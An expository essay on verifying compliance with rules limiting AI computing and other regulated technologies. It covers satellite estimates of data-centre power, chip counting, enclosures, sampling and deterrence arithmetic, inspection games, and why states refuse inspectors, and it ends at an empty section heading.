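# Verifying compliance through inspection and enclosure, for AI and other regulated technologies

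## Physical access, enclosure and enforceable rules

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is following a rule. Governments have used it for decades to control nuclear and chemical weapons, and since about 2023 a few researchers have been studying how it might work for artificial intelligence. How much a verifier can learn from outside a facility depends on the rule. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much electricity it draws, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

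Outside observers can already estimate the power capacity of AI data centres well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute does this, starting from the heat that computers give off. Analysts find a site in satellite images, count its cooling units and their fans, and use these to estimate the power of the machines inside. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each yielded an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. The institute expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and on 3 December 2026 it put its coverage at 46 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. It sometimes cannot determine who uses the machines, or in what proportion.

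The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is fairly optimistic about such images, but not about seeing inside a finished building. The images show construction, cooling plant and substations, and one taken before the roof went on may show how many rows of racks the builders planned. They don't show what the finished machines compute.

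### Chips, models and the case for counting chips

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A data centre houses these chips in racks, powers and cools them, and connects them with fast cables so that thousands can work on one task. The largest data centres are industrial in scale, and a one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

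The chips work on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The chips run examples through the model, measure the errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, often for months. Inference is the use of the finished model. A customer sends a question, and the chips compute an answer without changing the weights. The same chips can do either job, so a power estimate made from outside is only weak evidence of which one they are doing.

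A rule on AI could apply to data, algorithms, weights or chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on the most capable general-purpose models, argues for chips. They are detectable, because thousands of them together need a large building and a great deal of power. They are excludable, because a chip held by one buyer is unavailable to others and a government can withhold it. They are also quantifiable, because anyone who knows their type and number can work out how much calculation they can do. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, which makes it an obvious starting point for controls. Weights and algorithms are much harder to control. A thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

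The arithmetic behind the counting is simple. The operations that a set of chips can perform have a ceiling:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days could do at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and in practice would do considerably fewer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation used to train the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ operations. A verifier who knows the chip count can therefore calculate the largest training run that could have taken place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the next step, "compute accounting", in which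 the operator shows that permitted work used so many chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden run.

A compute ceiling is only as reliable as the count of operations behind it, and it permits more capable models over time as better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Developers can rent chips in another country, and distributed training lets them combine several smaller sites, so a verifier may have to watch centres that look too small to matter. Chip controls also do little once someone has copied a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Some models fit on a single chip (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accepts this limitation and confines its proposals to work that occupies thousands of high-end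 chips for several months.

### Declarations, completeness and enclosure

The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Baker and colleagues took both terms from computer security. The prover may be a company facing a regulator or a state facing other states. It first declares what it holds, where it is and what it is for. The verifier then has to determine whether the declaration is correct, meaning that its contents are true, and complete, meaning that no undeclared sites, materials or chips exist. The United Nations divides the checking into monitoring, technical analysis of the results, and a judgement on compliance, and it acknowledges that the process is political as well as technical.

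Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verification by how a prover could cheat. The prover could lie about what a computing cluster did, truthfully describe a forbidden use and hope nobody notices, run unreported work on a declared cluster, or build a cluster that it never declares. A sensible cheat picks whichever method the verifier checks worst, so strong checks on one method do not make up for weak checks on another. Access to declared sites helps against the first three methods but not against an undeclared cluster, because the verifier does not know where it is.

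An inspector's knowledge also becomes outdated after she leaves. If she counts 10,000 chips in March and 10,000 again in September, 2,000 of them could still have been somewhere else during the summer. To rule this out, inspectors need continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record, from seals, cameras or guards, that an item has not changed since the last check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses seals for this purpose. Each seal has its own identifier, and inspectors examine it for damage when they return.

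An enclosure is a guarded boundary around a site, a room, a rack or a chip, which nothing relevant can cross without being recorded. This is useful for AI because the verifier doesn't need to understand the hardware inside, and nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip. Harack and colleagues point out that such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, that no known method can image them all without destroying the chip, and that tests on dozens of chips do not prove that the next one is identical. The verifier can instead place simpler equipment, which both sides have examined, at the boundary.

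Scher and Thiergart describe a way to let chips serve a model while limiting their use in training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large sets of corrections to the weights, whereas answers to customers are short pieces of text. A group of, say, 128 chips could therefore communicate freely among themselves, while the cable leading out is throttled until it can carry text but not the corrections. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run, and the verifier would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would also need physical access, because someone has to confirm that the throttled cable is the only way out. Harack and colleagues warn that this gets harder to confirm as transmitters shrink and small drones become able to carry them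 in.

### What makes a rule enforceable

A rule is enforceable when it defines what counts as a breach, a breach leaves an observable trace, someone has the right to reach that trace, the evidence points to a responsible party, and a consequence follows soon enough to matter. If one of these conditions is missing, the others do little good.

In Memphis, outside observers were able to check a limit on gas turbines without going indoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. The limit was a plain number, the turbines' exhaust stacks were visible from the air, and the photographer did not need the company's consent. The site also had a known operator. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the surplus. A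 satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, and by then xAI had approval to run 15 permanent ones.

A rule that nobody may train a model with more than a set number of operations defines what counts as a breach. That number may not capture the danger, but inspection cannot fix a badly drawn rule. A breach is hard to detect from outside because its traces are activity logs, traffic between chips and detailed power readings at the racks, nearly all of which are indoors.

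Inspectors therefore need a right of entry, which among states comes from consent. UN principles reproduced in slides by the Institute for Science and International Security (2003) describe verification as something the parties to an agreement do themselves, or that an organisation does at their request and with their explicit consent. Once a party has agreed to admit inspectors, refusing them entry is itself a breach, and one that outsiders can detect even when they cannot detect a training run. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a substantive violation from a refusal to cooperate, as already happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

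Responsibility for a violation is harder to establish with computing than with turbines, because one firm may own the building while another rents the chips, and the host government may or may not have known about the violation. Physical evidence partly solves this problem. An inspector who reads an identifier off a chip in a particular rack can link a log to a machine and the machine to its owner. To address the rest, Baker and colleagues suggest reporting duties, under which a cloud company or government that should have noticed a violation but failed to report it would itself come under suspicion.

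The timing of inspections also matters. Wasil and colleagues want a warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A large training run lasts months, so an annual visit could easily come after the developer has finished the model and copied its weights elsewhere. Discovering the breach then may justify punishment but cannot undo it.

An inspection regime also needs a way to penalize the violations it finds. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to states. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious breach of an AI agreement, ranging from reciprocal non-compliance to sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack. For ambiguous findings, they propose gentler steps, starting with a request for clarification. The size of the penalty needed to deter violations depends partly on how often inspectors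 check.

### Sorting methods by the permission they need

A common way of sorting verification methods comes from Wasil and colleagues, who asked whose cooperation each of ten methods requires.

| Class | What it requires | Methods | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | No permission from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Bury the data centre, pump its heat into a large body of water, use older or home-made chips |
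| Access-dependent methods | The state admits inspectors | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hide hardware, doctor logs, move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Hardware-dependent methods | Chip makers build in agreed features | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden use | Alter the chip or its built-in software, fake its location |

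"National technical means" is an old arms-control term for satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state uses without the other side's permission. Whistleblowers do not quite fit the term, because a determined state can cut its staff off from the outside world. One remedy that Wasil and colleagues propose, regular in-person interviews, requires that state to grant access.

The classes depend on one another more than the table shows. Inspectors who enter a data centre can count chips straight away, but to learn whether those chips ran a forbidden training job, they would probably need chips that keep activity logs, which is a hardware requirement. Hardware methods also depend on physical security. A chip can attest to its location or software by sending a statement signed with a secret key stored inside it, but anyone who extracts the key can forge the statement. Baker and colleagues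 therefore call for random inspections wherever a chip's protections would reveal tampering but not prevent it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is similarly cautious about confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither reveals to the other. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

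Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once, whereas trustworthy location reports from the chips probably have to wait until their keys are better protected. But inspections are intrusive, and a state with secrets in the building may refuse them.

### Forms of access

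A routine visit follows an agreed schedule or quota, such as the 18 inspections a year under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Resident inspectors stay at a facility and watch it for as long as it operates. Continuous monitoring uses cameras, seals or sensors to record what happens when no inspector is there, although Wasil and colleagues use the term to mean inspectors who are always present.

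For AI, the choice among them depends largely on the number of chips. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023, by a count that Harack and colleagues cite, and they consider frequent inspection of every chip infeasible. They propose that inspectors confirm the hardware when a data centre first comes under an agreement, re-examine small parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and randomly check whatever cannot be examined remotely. Instruments would monitor the hardware between visits, and on most visits the inspectors would see only a sample.

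## The arithmetic of inspection and deterrence

A small sample can reveal a lot about a very large number of chips. Suppose that a share f of the items on a list break a rule, and an inspector picks one at random. The chance that she picks a compliant item is 1 − f. If she makes n independent picks, the chance that all of them are compliant is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that she finds at least one violation is

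1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the items violate the rule, 300 checks will find at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent do, an equal chance of finding one takes 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, an inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation needs about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of items that violate the rule.

The size of the fleet does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on ten thousand. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives these figures in support of a proposed monitoring system for existing data centres:

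| Random checks | Chance of finding a 1% violation rate | Chance of finding a 0.1% violation rate | If all checks are clean, 95% confidence that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | ~100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | ~100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The table gives limits on the share of violations, not their number. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Checking about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million, would be enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent. But 0.028 per cent of 17 billion is still almost five million requests a day. That many violations may not matter if the rule caps the total computing spent on some purpose, but they would matter if it bans something that does harm the first time it happens.

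Random sampling often misses rare violations. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) studies audits in which the owner of a private dataset reveals only part of it. If each item has a 10 per cent chance of selection, an audit has a more than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10 per cent chance of picking a bad item if there is just one. A training run on thousands of chips is therefore much easier to detect by sampling than a model running on one chip.

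These figures assume that an inspector recognises every violation she examines. If she recognises only half of them, the effective violation rate halves, and 300 checks at a true rate of 1 per cent have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, instead of 95 per cent.

### Complete lists and items that stay put

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for forbidden work. An inspector who checks 300 of the declared chips at random has a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 2,000. Now suppose the company instead does this work on 2,000 other chips in a building it never declared. None of the declared chips is in violation, so the inspector would find nothing even by checking all 100,000.

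Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for data. Their method can show the quality of the items on a list, but not that the list is complete, and they point out that election auditors check completeness in a separate audit. For data centres, Baker and colleagues would borrow the IAEA practice of design information verification to check that nobody has built a hidden room for undeclared chips. Unknown buildings remain a problem, and Harack and colleagues note that it is hard for a prover to show it has no secret parallel infrastructure.

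The items must also stay unchanged until the inspector reaches them. An operator that learns an hour ahead which rack she will examine can stop the forbidden job or swap the machines. Karamuk and colleagues solve this problem for digital records by having the owner register a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent servers before the sample is selected. A public source of random numbers, which neither the owner nor the auditor controls, then selects the sample. If the owner alters an item after that, it no longer matches its fingerprint.

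The owner must also be unable to repeat the draw. If ten items in a list of 1,000 are bad, a 10 per cent sample misses all ten about 35 per cent of the time. An owner who could secretly draw five samples and publish the most favourable one would avoid detection 88 per cent of the time.

A chip has no fingerprint that its operator could register in this way, so the inspector needs a physical enclosure instead. If nothing can cross the boundary unrecorded, the inspector can make a complete list of what is inside, and the operator cannot swap a chip after the inspector selects it for checking.

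### When cheating stops paying

Finding a violation deters cheating only if the cheat expects to suffer for it. Let G be the gain from cheating without punishment and L the loss when punishment follows, both measured against what the party would have had by complying. Let p be the probability of detection, and q the probability that a consequence follows detection. The cheat then loses L with probability pq and gains G the rest of the time, so the expected value of cheating is

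(1 − pq)G − pqL

This is negative, and cheating fails to pay, only if

pq > G/(G + L)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. If punishment always follows detection, an inspector needs only that chance of finding the violation to deter it. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, ten random checks are enough, whereas a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation takes 300. Heavy and certain penalties can therefore make up for very few checks.

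Excellent inspection cannot make up for a low chance of punishment. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the product is 4.75 per cent, about half the threshold, and the cheat can expect a net gain of 4.8. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 5 per cent. The loss would have to double, to about 200, before cheating stopped being worthwhile.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state considering whether to break an arms-control treaty, but assumes that detection always brings punishment. The formula also depends heavily on the size of the gain. If a government thought a forbidden AI system would be worth 1,000 on this scale, against a loss of 100, the threshold would rise to 91 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of either number for AI, so the formula is more useful for comparing inspection schemes than for declaring one sufficient.

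### Inspection games and random visits

In the calculation above, p is fixed, but in practice the cheat and the inspector adapt to each other. Game theorists began to study this seriously in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on arms-control inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models that followed, in fields from auditing to environmental surveillance, and treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

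Avenhaus explains the basic game with ticket inspectors in Munich. If inspectors never come, passengers have no financial reason to pay. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays, and the transport company spends money on inspectors without collecting any fines. The company would then do better to check less often, but passengers would start dodging fares again. No fixed choice is stable for either side, so in equilibrium both choose at random. The passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, the company should check one passenger in twenty.

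Munich's actual figures were close to this rule, in which case the model predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of it. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, so the checks were less random than they looked.

Oddly, a heavier penalty does not lower the equilibrium crime rate in the basic game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives that rate as k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection and r is the inspector's reward for catching a violator. A larger L always helps in the deterrence formula because the formula holds p constant, whereas the inspector in the game inspects less often as the penalty rises.

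An inspector can avoid this outcome by committing to a schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who publicly lets a "roulette wheel", or another random device whose odds the other side can verify, decide whether she inspects. She inspects at the same rate as before, but the other party now complies for as long as she has inspections left. The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who expects compliance would rather skip the inspection. A treaty could make it binding by protecting the inspection budget and requiring the inspector to carry out every visit that the draw selects.

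Von Stengel's model also shows the danger of a known quota of inspections. If there are two years, one available visit and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should visit in the first year with a probability of only one third. An early visit leaves none for the second year, and the other party, knowing this, will violate the rule then. Any fixed number of visits may leave a period after the last one when a violator is safe from inspection. Von Stengel mentions a possible remedy as an extension of the model, in which the treaty sets an overall frequency of inspections and a public random draw determines their number.

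### Cheats who want to stay hidden

Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, brought similar reasoning into cryptography. They studied parties who compute something together without revealing their private data to each other. Cryptographers had mostly designed for one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious opponent may do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was generally too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell therefore proposed a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, institutions and diplomats.

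Covert security, a definition from cryptography, requires the honest parties to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, called the deterrence factor ε. In one protocol that meets this definition, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other party opens and checks all but one, then uses the remaining copy. When a second safeguard is set to match the number of copies, ε is one half with three copies and about 0.9 with ten. The protocol is much faster than those that give full protection, but a party that cheats can still succeed by luck.

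Cankaya applies the idea to rival states. A government that cheats while remaining in an agreement has to avoid detection every time. If each attempt carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the risk of being caught at least once in twenty attempts is 88 per cent. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect methods without having to make every violation impossible. The model does not fit a government that is ready to expel the inspectors and carry on openly. Inspection may give the other parties some warning of such a break, but only the consequences can deter it.

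Aumann and Lindell also observe that deterrence is weaker when a caught cheat keeps the proceeds, as if a bank robber could keep the stolen money. Keeping the gain reduces L. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20, the detection threshold is 33 per cent if the cheat has to give up the gain and 50 per cent if it does not. A developer would keep its gain if it had already copied a forbidden model's weights elsewhere before being caught.

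### False alarms, attribution and delay

An inspector can accuse a compliant party or miss a violation, and at a given level of effort she can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), for example, describes a detector that would notice when one of six nuclear reactors had stopped running. The design targets are no more than 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent missed detections, with an answer within 30 days.

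Even with those error rates, inspecting 1,000 sites of which ten were cheating would produce about fifty false alarms and nine true ones. More than four in five accusations would be wrong, and governments would soon hesitate to punish anyone based on an alarm, which would reduce q. The sampling formula also applies to errors by the inspector's own equipment. If each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

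False alarms also make compliance less attractive, because an honest party pays for them too. In Avenhaus's model, a false alarm costs the compliant party an amount F and happens with probability α. If punishment always follows detection, the threshold for p becomes

(G + αF)/(G + L)

With G = 10, L = 100, F = 20 and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 9.1 to 10 per cent. The increase is small, but frequent or humiliating false alarms would raise the threshold much further. Avenhaus finds that an inspector can still secure compliance by announcing a false-alarm rate in advance and always inspecting. The inspector should accept only as many false alarms as are needed to make cheating unattractive.

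After an alarm, inspectors also have to establish whether anyone cheated. Cankaya points out that a mismatch in a data centre's records might come from a cheat, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If a cheat can plausibly blame the equipment, detection deters much less. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn its typical errors, and agreeing on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of malfunction or malice. Karamuk and colleagues use a stricter rule in their auditing method, counting an audit as failed if any required server did not complete it. Otherwise, an owner who disliked a draw could abandon it and blame a faulty server. The rule means that honest owners will sometimes fail because of a real fault.

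An inspection system that detects and punishes every violation can still fail to deter if detection comes too late. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes a 1972 IAEA document in which the stated aim of nuclear safeguards is to deter "by the risk of early detection". In some models the violator's gain grows with every day before discovery. Suppose a violator gains 10 a month and pays a penalty of 20 when inspectors find out. Discovery after one month leaves it 10 worse off than if it had complied, but discovery after three months leaves it 10 better off.

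The spacing of checks therefore matters as much as their number. If the violation rate is 1 per cent, ten random checks a day have a 9.6 per cent chance of finding a violation on the first day and a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within a month. That leaves two months to intervene in a 90-day training run, but it is probably too slow to stop the theft of a finished model.

### Iklé's question: what happens after detection?

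Fred Iklé, who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate on disarmament paid too much attention to p. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, argued that the risk of detection might not deter a violator unless the violator also feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He developed the point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which was mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article at length. Iklé warned that a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" other states' reaction. In the formula, discouraging or circumventing a reaction lowers q, and absorbing it lowers L.

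He gave several reasons to expect a low q. People around the world soon forget a violation. The injured government may not want to risk its other policies over a violation that has already happened. International organisations can help sustain the will to punish, but the violator can exploit their weaknesses.

Iklé also distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the injured side only catches up, the violator ends where it would have been without the treaty, an attitude he described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The formula supports this, at least when the violator would have been no worse off without a treaty. L is then zero and the threshold is G/G, or 100 per cent, so cheating is worthwhile if there is any chance of escaping. An AI agreement would have this weakness if the other parties responded to a forbidden training run only by starting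 their own, unless the violator feared the resulting race.

Punishment has to go further, and Iklé wrote that states would have to accept both a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper military competition. The formula leaves out these burdens on the punisher. This is its main weakness as a guide to treaties, because q tends to fall as L rises. Suppose that detection works 95 per cent of the time, and that states impose a penalty of 100 in one detected case out of five. The product pq is then 19 per cent, well above the 9.1 per cent threshold. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.99 per cent, but if it is so drastic that states impose it in only one detected case out of a hundred, pq falls to 0.95 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating.

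The formula allows for more imperfect enforcement than Iklé does. With a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and 95 per cent detection, punishment has to follow in only about one case in ten. An agreement could make punishment more likely by settling the response beforehand. Under a proposal in a War on the Rocks analysis of AI arms control, the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would leave a violator less room to argue after its discovery.

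Roberts found that states had far more tools for enforcement in 2001 than in 1961, including specialised treaty bodies and a larger role for the UN Security Council. But he also described new obstacles. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. Other governments sometimes believed an accusation but did not feel threatened. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. International inspectors with physical evidence can help settle disputes about the facts, but they cannot make a distant government willing to accept the burden of punishing the violator.

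## Why access is refused: secrecy and dual use

Inspections deter nobody if the inspectors cannot get in, and states have often refused to admit them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see how to attack the state she is inspecting. They use this to explain why rivals fail to agree not to build more weapons, even though arms races are expensive and both sides could usually gain from such an agreement. The standard explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

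### A minimum and a maximum of access

Their model has a prover, which could build new weapons, and a verifier, which wants to prevent this. In each round the verifier either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers the prover a share of whatever they are disputing. The prover decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still secretly invest in weapons at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of the new weapons. If it fails, the verifier detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the prover lets inspectors in than when the verifier has only spies and satellites.

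A deal rewards the prover for not arming. The most the verifier can offer is S, the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Let W be what the new weapons would be worth to the prover. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the prover complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

The left side is the reward the prover can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of S = 20, W = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.1, the expected gain is 8, and τ has to be at least one third. If satellites alone achieve that, the parties can sign a deal without inspections. If satellites achieve only 10 per cent, the prover has to allow inspections. More valuable weapons require closer monitoring, so doubling W to 200 raises the minimum τ to 89 per cent.

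There is also a maximum level of access that the prover can safely allow. The more the verifier learns about the prover's defences, the more it could gain by attacking or by building weapons to exploit their weaknesses. Beyond the maximum, the verifier would rather do this than keep the agreement, so the prover refuses access. Agreement is possible only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum that satisfies the verifier. In the example, the two sides can make a deal if the prover can safely allow a detection probability of 50 per cent, but not if it can safely allow only 20 per cent, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

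The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always agree, however tempting the weapons were. A verifier with perfect monitoring would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. This assumes the verifier does respond, which Iklé doubted.

The gap between the minimum and the maximum depends on the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production needs a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Bomb-making is quick and needs little space, so a state could hide it at many military bases and pass it off as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore have to visit bases full of unrelated secrets. Inspections are also riskier for a state that hides its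 economic troubles and military dissent than for one with a free press.

### How much of the record secrecy explains

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check the limits. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Allied supervision of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had shown that such inspections could work, but Britain did not want them at home. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France might then stop believing British promises to defend it.

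After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had reason to fear that inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed his weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security, according to Coe and Vaynman, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Baker and colleagues' idea of presuming a violation from a refusal to cooperate would have led to the wrong conclusion here.

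Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to establish, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might have gone to war even with proof that he had disarmed.

Their cases, which also include the Cold War, cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But politics may also help explain why there are so few agreements. Panda and James McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) describes the main obstacles to nuclear verification as political, both at home and abroad. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the risk of espionage matters. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult largely because of secrecy,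 since each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role of its own. According to New Books Network's summary, her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make agreement possible.

### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that two properties of a technology help explain when states will accept inspections. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, the verifier needs more access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector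 sees more that is unrelated to the agreement, so the prover wants to allow less access.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Prospects were worst in what they call the "dead zone", where uses are hard to tell apart and integration is high. This zone includes drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, space technology.

| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | Result |
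|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hardly, until a state builds a weapon | Little | Intrusive inspections of civilian plants |
| Chemical | Hardly | Little in armed forces, deeply in industry | Inspections, with limits to protect companies |
| Biological, since 1953 | Hardly | Deeply | A ban without a verification system |
| AI | Hardly, in Vaynman and Volpe's forecast | Increasingly | Disputed |

Nuclear technology is relatively easy to inspect, despite its dangers. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside. But these plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspection reveals little about either. A biotechnology plant is just as ambiguous and is much more likely to contain valuable secrets unrelated to weapons, which contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol.

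Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to separate over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of this success to the changes in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. If the changes in the rockets mattered, then separating military from civilian equipment can make a rule easier to verify even without better sensors. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

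Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, because any sign of a system's purpose may be deep in its code, and a government that reveals the code may give away secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

There is good reason to doubt that this forecast applies to every AI rule. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only enable or improve other weapons from their 24 cases, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so the forecast goes beyond their evidence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are visible industrial sites, but a single one may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Harack and colleagues think that five years of serious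 effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very difficult to check. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, considers a ban on all military AI probably infeasible but thinks limits on particular uses may be possible.

A rule that covers all uses of a technology can also reduce the need to distinguish military from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to verify but might have cost the economy too much. Similarly, if every AI training run were subject to a size limit, an inspector would only need to know whether a run was too large, not whether it was military. But the limit would also restrict useful civilian work, and the inspector might still see military secrets in the data centre.

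### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

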